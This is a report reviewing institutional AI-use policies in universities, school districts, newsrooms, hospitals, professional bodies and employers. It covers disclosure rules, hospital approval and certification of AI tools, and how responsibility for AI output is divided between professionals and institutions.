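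Students responded better to the rule that they answer for errors in AI output. Several said they already checked chatbot output because their name was on the work. Both rules discourage students from handing in whatever a chatbot produces, but this one treats AI use as something a responsible person might do, while the other treats it as a possible offence. Mehreen and colleagues conclude that this difference in wording can determine whether students hide their AI use or acknowledge it.

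The interviews support a weaker conclusion, because participants described how they felt about wording that the researchers showed them, and nobody compared students who had received different versions. Classroom attitudes may also matter more than the syllabus wording. One student who found disclosure routine had an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations. That student might have been just as open under a sternly worded rule.

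Instructors and students both chose disclosure more often than any other rule, and 13 instructors and 12 students discussed it. Students liked it because writing a sentence about AI use is much easier than marking every AI-generated phrase or handing over a full chat history. Several instructors objected that they learn too little from that sentence. "I used ChatGPT" could mean that a student checked spelling or generated a whole essay. A university could demand more detail, but that would give students more work and more to worry about.

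The most common rule, asking the instructor before using AI, has drawbacks. One instructor thought it reasonable in principle but impractical in a class of 200. One student avoided asking for fear of learning that AI was forbidden while everyone else went on using it. Although 92 universities mention confidentiality, only two instructors and five students chose to discuss it.

### Permissive wording and where it stops

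Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, tried to measure how firmly universities word their AI policies. They collected 130 policies from American research universities in 34 states and counted strong words, such as "must" and "prohibited", and weak ones, such as "may" and "can". Weak words outnumbered strong ones in 95 per cent of the policies.

Counting weak words such as "may" and "can" is a crude way to measure how permissive a policy is. "You may not use ChatGPT" is a prohibition, but it contains a weak word, and Manikonda and Outlaw describe no correction for negatives. A warning that chatbots can invent facts also counts as weak. The figure shows that universities seldom write in commands, but not that 95 per cent of them permit AI. Several universities show caution more plainly by calling their document "guidelines", which led Manikonda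 and Outlaw to wonder whether the contents are mandatory.

*Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) examines 2025 documents from the 50 flagship universities, the leading public university in each US state. All 50 let instructors decide how students may use AI in a course, and 44 supply sample syllabus statements, typically ranging from a ban to broad permission. Fifteen require students to disclose AI use, and 34 recommend disclosure. Only 17 mention AI in their academic-integrity codes, while the others rely on older language about unauthorised help.

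The universities are firmer about data. Forty-six give guidance on which information staff and students may enter into AI tools or which tools they should use, and seven of those require approved tools in some settings. It makes sense that administrators keep that decision for themselves, because an employee who uploads student records could put the whole university in breach of federal privacy law, while an instructor who allows too much AI in an essay creates a problem for only one course.

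LaFrance considers the shared arrangement consistent with isomorphism, but it could also have a common cause. Long before chatbots, American instructors controlled their own courses and administrators guarded student records, so each university could have fitted AI into that division of labour independently. LaFrance also describes AI policy as reinforcing established authority, which fits this explanation.

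Researchers who sum up a university's attitude in one label get different results. LaFrance judged 32 of the flagships balanced, ten innovation-oriented and eight restrictive. Hedrih (2025), in *Most top US research universities now encourage generative AI use*, reports a study of 116 research universities which found that 63 per cent encouraged generative AI. Both findings can be true, because a university that runs AI workshops for its staff may still let an instructor ban AI from an exam.

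Manikonda and Outlaw also looked for AI policies below the university level and found only eight business schools with their own. These policies mostly covered teaching and particular tools, while the parent universities' policies focused more on data security and purchasing. The text of most of the eight differed noticeably from the university's. At other business schools, a finance student's rules probably come from the university's general guidance and whatever the instructor adds.

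### Universities outside the United States

Universities outside the United States also give instructors discretion over AI use. Parker and colleagues (2025) examined 343 universities in five countries. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) summarises their main finding as widespread instructor discretion, with regional differences in the reasons universities give and how much detail they provide. In Canada, *Silent on Code?* (2026) found 26 polytechnics and research universities with guidance on disclosure and the same number with guidance on syllabus statements. None named a coding assistant, an AI tool that helps to write software, so computing students have to work out how rules about essays apply to programs.

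Government has a larger role in East Asia. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 124 documents from leading universities in the United States, Japan and China. It included only documents that the universities had issued centrally by November 2024. All 31 American universities had guidance, for a total of 80 documents. The 37 Japanese universities had 37 documents in total, but ten had none. The 42 Chinese universities had seven documents in total.

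Li and colleagues found that Japanese universities followed their education ministry closely and concentrated on ethics and risk, offering little practical help to people who wanted to use AI. Chinese universities, in a government-directed system, began using AI before writing many policies about it, so the number of policies is not a reliable measure of how much a university uses AI. The Chinese finding is two years old, and some of those universities may have published rules since.

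### European newsrooms, universities and the AI Act

*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares AI policies from ten European universities and ten European news organisations, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Der Spiegel*. The researchers wanted to know whether these organisations had noticed problems that the EU's AI Act overlooks. They checked 27 universities to find ten with public guidelines, so the sample excludes institutions that had published none, including six in France.

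All ten newsrooms require a person to review AI output before publication, and nearly all require a label or other disclosure. The Dutch news agency ANP and *Der Spiegel* allow AI to draft articles under human supervision, while the *Financial Times*, *Le Parisien* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* promise that people write theirs. The *Financial Times* and the Norwegian tabloid *VG* forbid photorealistic AI images, which ANP, *Le Parisien* and *Der Spiegel* allow.

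The universities' policies resemble those of American universities. Seven let teachers set restrictions on AI in coursework or exams, eight have a rule or warning about declaring AI use, and nine warn about private data. ETH Zurich goes further and forbids teachers to leave grading entirely to AI.

Kaffee and colleagues found that both groups share the AI Act's general concern with human oversight and transparency, but they identified several gaps in the act:

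- The act requires developers and deployers to train the people who work with their AI systems. Some universities also want students to learn how to question AI output, and the act does not cover them.
- The act requires disclosure of some AI-generated content but doesn't explain how a student or journalist should record AI assistance. The *Financial Times* keeps an internal register of its AI use.
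- *The Guardian* wants fair payment for people whose work companies use to train AI, which the act leaves to copyright law.
- Some universities worry that students who can pay for better tools will have an advantage, a problem the act doesn't directly address.
- The act asks for documentation of energy use but no reduction in it.

Legislators can learn the most from the gap in recording AI assistance, because organisations have already tried different solutions. The environmental gap is less persuasive, since only three of the universities and none of the newsrooms mentioned the subject. It is also debatable whether unequal access to paid chatbots belongs in the AI Act, which is mostly about the safety of products and their uses. An education ministry could address unequal access by buying licences.

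Kaffee and colleagues underestimate the act by treating newsrooms that publish AI-generated content as having no duties under it. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Since all ten newsrooms insist on human review, most of their articles would qualify for the exemption. Their own disclosure rules therefore go further than the act's, which strengthens the paper's argument that organisations can be ahead of legislators. The comparison dates from February 2025, before the 2026 amendment, so some details of the act may have changed.

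### The same essay at twenty Australian universities

Universities that share general principles can still treat the same student differently. Poudyal tested this by writing 15 short cases and working out how the published rules of 20 Australian universities would classify each one. In 12 cases, the student used AI for an outline, for rewriting, for one paragraph or for most of a first draft, and either disclosed it, said nothing or falsely denied it. The other three covered finding sources, inventing references and breaking an explicit ban.

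| What the student did | Allowed with conditions | Possible breach | Prohibited | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI outline and disclosed it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Had AI rewrite the language and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Kept one AI-drafted paragraph and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Had AI write most of the first draft and disclosed it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Found sources with AI and checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
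| Submitted references that AI had invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Used an AI outline when the assignment banned AI, and disclosed it | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

None of the 300 case-university combinations counted as clearly permitted, because Poudyal reserved that category for unconditional permission. The universities agreed completely only when the assignment itself banned AI. They disagreed most over rewriting and the single paragraph, where an honest student could follow the rules at one university and break them at another.

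Poudyal measured how divided the universities are with normalised Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5), where pᵢ is the share of universities in each of the five categories. The score is 0 if every university gives the same answer and 1 if they are spread evenly across all five. Disclosed rewriting scores 0.80. Finding sources scores 0.38 because most of the universities give no clear answer on it. In general, the rules cover AI text that stays in the finished essay much better than AI help with planning or research.

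Disclosure mattered less than its popularity suggests. When Poudyal changed the rewriting case so that the student didn't disclose using AI, the classification stayed the same at 14 of the 20 universities. Many of them forbid AI unless someone in authority has allowed it, so a student who discloses unauthorised use is admitting to a breach. Others allow some uses as long as the student acknowledges them. A student who moved from one kind of university to the other could get into trouble for doing what the first one allowed.

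The default rule, which applies when the instructor has said nothing, explains much of the uncertainty. Neither Curtin University nor RMIT University had a binding rule that addressed AI in any of the 15 cases. Curtin's non-binding guidance settled 14 of them by requiring written permission. RMIT refers students to their course requirements but has no fallback if those don't mention AI, and ten cases there had no clear answer.

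Wang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, studied 104 leading American universities and found that 57 let instructors decide whether to allow AI. Of those, 27 banned AI unless the instructor allowed it. Two universities can therefore both leave the decision to instructors but have opposite rules for students whose instructor hasn't decided.

Poudyal's exact numbers are uncertain. An AI agent helped with the first coding, and Poudyal reviewed the 201 most doubtful classifications. A second person then coded a quarter of the combinations without AI and matched the original classification in only 57 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.40. Most of the disagreements were about whether a rule clearly prohibited something or only might prohibit it, and whether the documents gave permission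 or gave no answer. The categories may partly explain this. But if two people who study the policies closely often disagree, students can hardly be sure of reading them correctly.

### School districts

School policies give teachers much of the same discretion, but outright bans are more common. Britten (2026), in *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, placed 122 districts and schools in 38 American states on a five-level scale. The largest group, 44 per cent, let students use AI only when a teacher authorised it. Another 28 per cent had a formal framework with approved uses, and 3 per cent actively promoted AI. Seventeen per cent tightly restricted it, and 7 per cent prohibited it.

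The teacher-directed and restrictive groups are hard to separate because both can include policies that require a teacher's permission. The coder has to judge whether a document's emphasis is on delegating the decision or punishing dishonesty. More than 60 per cent of the sample falls into those two groups. Britten, who also advises districts on AI, describes prohibition as a way of buying time, which some of the districts with bans would dispute. The shares are better as a rough guide to the range of policies than as estimates for the country's thousands of districts.

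Britten found that 65 per cent of the policies were mainly for students, and only one was mainly for staff. Yet in most of the districts Britten works with, staff had created greater risks than students, for example by giving a chatbot special-education records without removing the children's details. Districts seem to have worried first about cheating and thought less about how adults might use the same tools.

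Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on this point in *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*. They reviewed 50 of Virginia's 131 school divisions (districts), made up of the 15 largest and 35 chosen at random. Nineteen had published a formal AI policy, and 13 of those addressed teachers and students together. The researchers found that such combined policies tend to be general, since the same sentence has to suit a teacher planning lessons and a pupil writing an essay. Britten's sample included student handbooks, which may explain why its main audience was so often students.

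In Virginia, 27 school divisions published AI guidelines, which were more common than policies. Only two of the 23 rural divisions had a policy. The texts share many phrases and ideas. Divisions repeatedly promise that AI will support teachers without replacing them, and they usually include rules on privacy and academic honesty. They differ more on practical matters. One county approves a single AI tool for pupils, another recommends several to its teachers, and many name none.

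The Virginia documents also cast doubt on Britten's conclusion that state guidance was not reliably reaching local policy. Britten based this on the finding that 63 per cent of the districts and schools were in states with official AI guidance but only 16 per cent referred to it. In many of the Virginia divisions' documents, Lee and colleagues recognised language from the governor's 2024 order on AI in schools. A district can borrow from the state without mentioning it, so a count of explicit references probably understates the state's influence.

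Large districts have changed their AI policies more than once. *Governing GenAI through Redefinition, Regulation, and Innovation* (2026), a study of the twelve largest American districts published in May, describes a rapid shift from reactive bans to proactive management. Chicago's guidebook, for example, encourages pupils to use approved tools as a "co-pilot" and to double-check the output, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*. But by September the two largest districts, New York and Los Angeles, had announced new bans on student use, Klein (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Even an accurate study of policy texts can therefore be out of date a few months after it appears.

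Comparable counts of school policies in Europe, Asia and Australia are scarce. There are also fewer local policies to count where a national government decides, as Norway's did for primary schools.

### Whether anyone reads or enforces the rules

All of these studies start from public documents. Lee and colleagues note that some Virginia divisions keep their AI guidance behind staff logins, so a division that seems to have no rules may have detailed ones. An audit by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that two-fifths of UK universities had no public AI policy. Times Higher Education's *University AI policies 'promise support but deliver surveillance'* (2026) quotes the institute's complaint that many of the published policies "use the language of education while operating as compliance instruments".

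A published rule may also never reach the people it is for. Researchers could identify AI training for teachers in only eight of the 19 Virginia divisions with a formal policy. University students usually get their rules from the syllabus, which most studies of institutional policy leave out. *Does AI Policy Matter for Learning?*, a study of syllabuses across the Universities of Wisconsin, found that instructors differed widely in how much AI they allowed. Letting the instructor decide may be the most consistent rule in American higher education, but it means that students face very different rules from course to course.

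Policy texts are least useful as evidence of whether rules are enforced. One student told Mehreen and colleagues about a course that banned AI but had no apparent consequences for using it. Another had watched classmates ignore the rules and get better grades. A third assumed that instructors ran essays through AI detectors but did not know whether any did. One instructor said the university discouraged detectors, so compliance was a matter of trust.

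AI detectors sometimes flag honest students' work, so universities have good reason to be wary of them. Several of the flagship universities LaFrance covers advise instructors not to treat a detector's result as sufficient proof of misconduct. Nearly every university has some form of disclosure rule, but this caution about detectors leaves the rule dependent on students' honesty. Disciplinary records would give only a partial picture of compliance, because they would include students whom instructors wrongly accused and miss those who used AI without anyone noticing.

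## What hospitals and professional bodies require

Universities struggle to enforce their AI rules because students can open a chatbot anywhere. Hospitals have more control over the tools they buy, since software that reads scans or works inside the medical record needs a contract, installation and access to patient data. Much of a hospital's AI policy is therefore a procedure for deciding which tools to allow. Professional bodies deal with the later stage, when a doctor or lawyer must decide how far to trust a tool's output.

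### How a hospital approves an AI tool

Two American health systems have published much of their procedure for reviewing AI. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the one they designed for Advocate Health, a large system in the Southeast and Midwest, in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. Duke Health, in North Carolina, posts its forms online. Suppose an emergency department in such a system wants a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

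To start the process at Advocate, a clinical leader has to take responsibility for the program and fill in an intake form. On the form, the leader explains what problem the program would solve, how staff would use it, what evidence supports it, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and what the worst case would be. For a sepsis program, the worst case might be that nurses stop watching a patient whom the program has wrongly marked as safe.

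Hospitals differ on which tools need a request. According to Duke Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, even a formula that clinicians wrote from their own experience. Advocate exempts simple scores that a user can be expected to judge unaided, and tools under study in approved research with patients' consent. It also exempts AI built into physical medical devices, because the FDA already regulates those.

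Advocate next rates each tool as low, moderate or high risk for its intended use. Its reviewers, who have training in data science, use a short checklist to identify low-risk tools and a much longer review for the rest. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, offers hospitals a more detailed rating tool. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for New York health centres, lists eleven patient-safety factors to rate and defines three of them.

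| Factor | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patient | Back-office work | Indirect effect on care, such as scheduling | Informs a clinician's judgement or deals with patients directly |
| Expert review before anyone acts on the output | Always | Optional | Never |
| Hospital's access to the training data | Complete | Partial | None |

The sepsis program would rate high on the first factor, because doctors would use it to decide on treatment, and low on the second if a doctor always reviewed the alert before acting. It would probably rate high on the third, since vendors seldom show customers their training data.

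A committee then decides. Advocate's reviewers can escalate a tool to a body with ethical, legal, technical and clinical expertise and the authority to act. Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health system, divides the work among a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on automation. Several people Wells and colleagues interviewed at Advocate feared that a slow, bureaucratic review would leave the health system behind its competitors.

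Approval should also depend on local validation, which means testing the tool on the hospital's own data. A vendor's accuracy figures can be true at two hospitals even though the program works well in one and badly in the other. Suppose the sepsis program catches 80 per cent of the patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47 per cent of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 do, it gives 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent are right, and nurses might soon start to ignore it.

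*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes four phases in Duke's full procedure, including a silent evaluation. In this phase, the program runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output, so the hospital can compare its predictions with what happened without putting anyone at risk. For tools on a faster track, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form, suggests a smaller test, such as reviewing the charts of a few representative patients. The form also lists local test results for tools the FDA has already cleared.

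Generative AI is harder to validate because there are many acceptable ways to summarise a visit, whereas a patient either develops sepsis or doesn't. Wells and colleagues concede that the usual statistical tests often can't be applied to it and suggest expert reviews and user feedback instead. These are weaker evidence, because a doctor may like a program that saves time without noticing what it leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 systematic review, found validation or evaluation in most of the frameworks it examined, though surveys suggest many hospitals skip local testing for some of their tools.

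Before the program goes live, the hospital trains the people who will use it. Duke's form calls for a training plan and a fact sheet with instructions. CHAI ranks training on the particular tool as a "must have" and general AI literacy as a "nice to have". That order makes sense for the sepsis program, since knowing what an alert means and what to do about it matters more to a nurse than knowing how machine learning works.

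AI tools need continued checking after launch because their accuracy can fall when the patients, the laboratory equipment or the vendor's software changes. Duke expects the team to choose its measures in advance and recommend how often to review them. At a later checkpoint, Duke also expects a report on how well the tool predicts, how it affects care and whether staff use it.

The last step is withdrawal. Duke's form includes "criteria for sunsetting or updating the tool" in the plan that a team submits before deployment. This is a good time to set them, because once staff depend on a program and the hospital has paid for it, managers have a reason to explain away bad results. However, the team proposes its own criteria, and the form sets no minimum.

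All this work requires staff. Duke's procedure covered 52 models when its designers first described it in print, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, and a small rural hospital may have nobody with data-science training. Catalonia addresses this by providing evaluation as a shared service. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, published in 2026, calls the region a notable exception among the health systems it covers, though Catalonia's arrangements were still at an early stage. In England, a national safety standard that predates ChatGPT requires health organisations that install clinical software to appoint a clinician as safety officer and keep a log of hazards. English hospitals could therefore fit AI into an existing duty, while American hospitals mostly had to design their own procedures.

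### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with CHAI on 17 September 2025. The guidance has seven elements and covers clinical tools as well as scheduling, billing and other administrative AI.

| Element | What hospitals should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Put people with technical expertise in charge, write policies for choosing and using AI, and keep the board informed |
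| Patient privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data, tell them when AI directly affects their care where appropriate, and get consent where relevant |
| Data security and use | Encrypt data, restrict access to it, and limit by contract what outsiders may do with it |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking how it performs locally |
| Voluntary, blinded safety reporting | Report AI-related harm and near misses in confidence to an independent organisation |
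| Risk and bias assessment | Find out whether anyone has tested the tool on the kinds of patients the hospital treats |
| Education and training | Train staff on the tools they use and show them where to find the hospital's AI policy |

The elements match the steps at Advocate and Duke fairly closely, as expected, since CHAI had spent three years collecting such practices from health systems. The wording is much looser than in either system's forms. Hospitals "should" do nearly everything on the list, often only "when possible" or "as appropriate". A hospital could say it followed the guidance whether it checked its sepsis program every month or every two years, although tools that drive clinical decisions are supposed to be checked more often.

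The element on safety reporting calls for more than a single hospital can do alone. If a vendor's update makes a program miss sepsis in older patients, each hospital might see only one or two cases, while an organisation that collects reports from hundreds of hospitals could spot the pattern. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

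The Joint Commission and CHAI also openly say they hope voluntary reporting will reduce the need for new regulation, which they fear could stifle innovation. Soft law here is partly a substitute for a statute as well as a trial run for one. Confidential reports may still give legislators better evidence than they have now, if the organisation that collects them publishes what it learns. But a patient could not use them to find out which hospital had the faulty program.

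In May 2026 CHAI followed the guidance with playbooks that turn it into worksheets, checklists and sample documents. CHAI (2026) says more than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop them. They cover eight areas, including the money and staff that oversight needs and the management of outside suppliers, both of which the guidance treats only briefly. The playbooks include AI contract terms from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. A small clinic without a specialist lawyer will probably copy these terms, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect in such a field. CHAI also invites companies that sell governance software to match their products to the playbooks, so some vendors will have a commercial interest in making them the standard.

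### Certification of the organisation

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work in early June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas:

- governance
- effective data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety, effectiveness and responsible use
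- transparency, education and training

Blinded reporting, a separate element of the guidance, has no heading of its own here, though an assessor might raise it under monitoring.

Sources differ slightly on who may apply. Fierce Healthcare reports that the programme is open to any healthcare organisation, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes it more narrowly, as one for American hospitals, critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones) and health systems. Hospitals and health systems qualify under both descriptions, but other organisations, such as dental practices, may need to confirm that they are eligible.

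The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and does not approve any AI product. A patient can therefore infer from a certificate that the hospital has a process for finding out whether its sepsis program works, but the program itself could be mediocre. Certifying the process is reasonable because the same product can succeed in one hospital and fail in another, and an approval of version 3 would mean little once the vendor released version 4. However, the certificate's value depends on how closely assessors examine the process.

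Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's digital chief, told Digital Health Insights (*Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026) that the certification assessor used "tracers", the method of an ordinary hospital inspection. The assessor picked one tool from the system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data used to evaluate it and the risk rating. The assessor also questioned the people who used the tool. An emergency nurse explained that staff weigh its output against everything else they know about the patient, as they would a white blood cell count.

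Talking to users is a good way to test whether a policy on the intranet has reached them. But a tracer that starts from the inventory will tend to miss tools that aren't in it. The nurse who pasted a patient's note into a chatbot on a personal phone was using such a tool, and an assessor would learn of it only if somebody mentioned it.

The certification is also flexible by design. In Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026), William Walders, the Joint Commission's digital chief, recalled that the designers had considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee but dropped the idea because a small hospital's chief operating officer may also be the person who fixes the boiler. Hospitals also decide for themselves which tools need review. Walders would leave out a washing machine with AI in it but would "probably" include a CT scanner, which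 Advocate's exclusion for physical devices might leave out. This flexibility keeps certification within reach of a clinic in rural Oklahoma, but it means that two certified organisations may have examined quite different things.

News coverage in late August 2026 identified one certified organisation. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced on 29 July that it was the first health system in the country to earn the certificate. The Joint Commission accredits or certifies more than 22,000 organisations, according to CHAI (2025), so this was a very small start, although CHAI's chief executive said that many of its members were preparing to follow. The assessment took three weeks, Healthcare Dive reported, and the fee varies with an organisation's type and size. Hackensack Meridian had already used its AI governance framework for four years, so its certificate is evidence that a well-prepared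 system can pass, but not that certification makes hospitals safer. Testing that would require comparing hospitals before and after they prepared for certification, or comparing certified hospitals with similar uncertified ones.

Certification could matter more if it became compulsory. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expected the 2025 guidance to influence future accreditation, on which Medicare payment often depends. In December 2026, the American College of Radiology, a professional body, announced a more specialised AI accreditation programme for radiology facilities. It plans to start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

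### What professional bodies ask of lawyers and doctors

Most professional bodies address individual practitioners. The American Bar Association's ethics committee issued its opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they don't have to become AI experts. They must check its output, and how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts can first read a few of the contracts and compare them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every remaining contract.

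The committee is stricter about confidentiality. If a tool learns from what users type, a client's information could later appear in an answer to someone else. Lawyers must therefore get the client's informed consent before entering that information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. They must disclose their use of AI if the client asks or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. In court, they are responsible for every citation, including any that a chatbot invented.

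The opinion also requires partners and managers to set clear policies on AI and train their staff, so a duty on individual lawyers gives every firm a reason to write an institutional policy. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend. If AI helps produce a draft in 15 minutes, the client pays for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing it.

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors. In April 2024 it adopted recommendations that make the doctor responsible for deciding to use AI and for responding properly to what it suggests. A doctor who follows the AI's advice should be able to give a medical reason for doing so, and one who rejects it should record why. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. Each board decides whether to apply the recommendations.

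The American Medical Association, a membership body that advocates for doctors, has no power over their licences. It too expects doctors to keep control of clinical decisions, and it prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise this. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under that policy, a hospital or insurer should be liable if it requires doctors to use a tool and this stops them from reducing the risk. In June 2025 the association added that clinical AI should come with safety data and explanations that doctors can interpret and act on. It wants an independent party, such as a regulator or a medical society, to judge whether a tool meets that standard, because developers have an interest in the result.

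Australia has a similar approach with a more direct link to discipline. Ahpra, the national agency that works with the professional boards to register health practitioners, published guidance on AI in 2024. Under the guidance, practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and they must still apply their own judgement when the medical-products regulator has approved a tool. They should know enough about the tool to use it safely, including its intended use and its limits. A doctor who uses an AI program to write up consultations has to check each record for accuracy, and should get the patient's consent if the program records the conversation.

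The bodies differ on disclosure and liability, but all expect professionals to answer for work done with AI, whichever tool they use. This rule needs no new statute because it rests on duties that lawyers and doctors already had, and it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. It also prevents lawyers from blaming a chatbot for an invented case. It resembles the university rule that students answer for errors in AI output.

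### Responsibility for a tool one cannot inspect

Critics object that the rule places responsibility on people who have little control. A doctor often didn't choose the sepsis program and can't examine its code or training data. For some models, even the developer can't fully explain a particular result. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate clinical AI, found a lack of clear guidelines on whether the developer, the institution or the clinician is liable.

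Hospitals buy note-writing programs to save doctors time, but a doctor who checked every sentence against a recording of the visit would save none. If the hospital books more patients because it expects the program to be fast, doctors still have the same duty to review the notes but can't realistically do it carefully.

The professional bodies have a fairly good reply to the first part of the objection. They ask professionals to judge the output and its use, which doesn't require understanding how the tool works. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and partners sign documents that junior lawyers drafted. The bar association expects more checking when the risk is higher. The medical boards' federation also says that whoever selects a tool, including a hospital, should educate doctors about it, let them see reports on its performance and regularly review whether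 it works. Regulators can help by making the output easier to judge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* notes that, for decision-support software the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, the agency's 2026 guidance emphasises that professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

The reply is more convincing for some kinds of output than for others. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and learn for certain whether the case exists. A doctor who has just seen the patient can correct a note that records the wrong dose. But when software predicts sepsis, a doctor at the bedside can't tell whether the alert is right until the patient gets worse or doesn't. In the hospital where only 14 per cent of alerts are right, a doctor who sees a few each week might never work out that figure, whereas the hospital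 can, because it has every patient's records.

Hospitals and professionals may also each rely on the other to catch mistakes. On CHAI's scale, a tool counts as lower risk on one factor if an expert always reviews its output, so the hospital treats the doctor's review as a safety measure. The doctor may assume that a tool the committee approved has been thoroughly tested. If the review is rushed and the testing was minimal, both can follow their rules and still miss an error.

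Some writers on clinical AI would therefore put more of the duty on the organisation. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* (2022) proposes that regulators treat hospitals that adapt software with vendors differently from manufacturers that sell a finished device. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* argues that an institution stays responsible for authorising and overseeing a tool locally, even when the vendor supplies the documentation and updates.

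Neither proposal would excuse a doctor who ignores an obviously sick patient because the program gave no alert. A fair division of responsibility would hold doctors responsible for what they could have noticed about the patient in front of them, and hospitals for what only their records could reveal. Hospitals would then have to tell doctors how often the program is wrong and give them enough time to disagree with its results.

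## What employers and union contracts require

Most employers don't have to explain to an accreditor how they chose their AI tools, so their policies are mainly instructions to staff. Workers who want limits on the employer's own use of AI usually have to bargain for them.

### The usual contents of an employer's policy

An employer's AI policy typically starts with a list of approved tools, or the name of someone to ask about new ones. It then lists data that staff may not enter, such as customer records and source code. Many employers sort information by sensitivity, so an employee might be allowed to paste a published press release into any chatbot, but a client's contract only into one that the company has bought.

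Other rules deal with AI output. The City of Boston's 2023 guidelines encourage city employees to experiment with AI but tell them to "fact check and review all content generated by AI". They also say staff should disclose their use of AI and keep private information out of their prompts.

Employers often rely on older rules to monitor AI use and punish misuse. A company that already reserves the right to inspect work email can usually inspect what staff type into a company chatbot, and a leak through a chatbot breaks the same confidentiality clause as a leak by email. When Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023, it warned staff in a memo that they could lose their jobs for a breach.

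An employer can largely solve the data problem by buying a private tool. Someone still has to review the tool's output, though, and a manager can't easily tell whether an employee checked a report or only skimmed it. This difference between the data problem and the review problem helps explain what happened to the best-known bans of 2023.

### Samsung, JPMorgan and Apple since 2023

JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. In *A major bank has banned ChatGPT*, a column for finance chiefs, Estrada (2023) asked whether readers' companies should "follow suit", a clear example of mimetic pressure. Samsung imposed its own restriction that spring, after engineers in its chip business pasted source code into ChatGPT. In May, Apple restricted ChatGPT for some workers and asked staff not to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023). Apple, too, worried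 that staff would upload confidential information.

All three companies now give staff generative AI, but they introduced it in different ways. JPMorgan built an internal product called LLM Suite, which a staff email described as "the firm's ChatGPT-like product". Fortune (2024) reported that about 50,000 employees had access to it by July 2024. JPMorganChase says the number reached 200,000 within eight months of the launch, partly because employees asked for it. CeFPro, a trade publisher, later put the number at about 250,000, with roughly half using the product every day.

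Apple introduced an internal chatbot, Enchanté, in November 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026), it runs only models Apple has approved, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, either locally or on private servers. Employees can upload documents to it, and 9to5Mac reports that an internal memo encourages them to use it for everyday tasks. Apple seems to have given its staff access to outside models while keeping control of where the data goes.

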